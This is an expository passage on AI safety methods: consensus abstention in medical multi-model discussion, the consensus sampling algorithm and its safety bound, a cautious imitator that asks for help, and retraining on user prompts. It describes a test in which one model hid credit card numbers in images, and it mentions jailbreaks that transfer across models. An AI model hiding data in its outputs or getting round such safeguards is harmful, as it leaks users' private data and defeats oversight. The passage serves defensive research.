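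Disagreement can still be a useful reason to abstain (to decline to answer or to ask a person), but its usefulness depends on when one measures it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied a system in which several models discuss medical questions until they reach a consensus. Given one right and one wrong consensus, choosing the one with stronger final agreement would be correct 51.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Choosing by a score based on how the consensus had formed, including who disagreed and for how long, would be correct 69.6% of the time. When the models saw evidence against their consensus, they gave it up in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases if it was wrong, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% if it was right. Abstaining after every such reversal would still let through 73.5% to 86.0% of the wrong answers.

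*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the models' probabilities instead of their votes. Suppose at least s of k models are safe, but nobody knows which.

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
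4. If it is rejected, start again. Abstain after R rejections.

If one of three models gives a dangerous response a probability of 30% and the two safe models each give it a probability of one in a million, the program accepts it about once in 100,000 times. In general, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This bound holds for each prompt separately, however unfamiliar.

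In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with R = 4 it never abstained. This was an easy case, because the source that hid the number gave its own pictures a probability of 1.

The guarantee is weaker for long texts, because two safe models may rarely give the same long response similar probabilities. Suppose that at every token one model splits its probability 60–40 between two words and the other splits it 40–60. After 1,000 tokens, the overlap between their distributions is less than one in 700 million, so a program that relies on this overlap would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers. The method also cannot help when too few models are safe on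 a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar remedy for imitation. Their cautious imitator considers every explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the explanations give an action probabilities of 50%, 40% and 0%, it gets 0%. When the explanations differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those it considers, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. Requests for help become rarer over time.

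Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so there is no experimental evidence for it. A group of trained networks could stand in for the plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If all the networks share a bias, the true explanation may be missing from the group, and the networks will agree on a bad action.

### Retraining on what users send

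Finally, developers can collect the prompts that users send and keep training on them. The density-ratio bound holds again once a new kind of prompt makes up a reasonable share of the training data.

Retraining improves average performance only after some users have received bad answers. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a new kind on which the model always fails. At a billion prompts a day, the model fails 10,000 times a day, or 300,000 times if retraining takes a month. Relying on retraining is therefore acceptable only when such failures do little harm.

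Prompts alone also don't show the model how to respond. Someone has to write or approve good responses, and a convincing mistake may end up in the training data. If a response seems good, its prompt may never reach a reviewer.

Training a model on text it helped to write creates another difficulty, because the target then depends on the model. In an extreme case, a model names a number and developers train it to answer with the next number up. The right answer changes after every round, so training never settles. Some alignment researchers suggest arranging models in generations, with each one learning only from people and earlier generations. The first generation would learn from human text alone, which would give every later one a fixed target. Later generations could still inherit an early mistake under this arrangement.

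Each round of retraining can also change the model's behaviour on other subjects, as fine-tuning on insecure code did, so developers have to repeat their stress tests on every new version.
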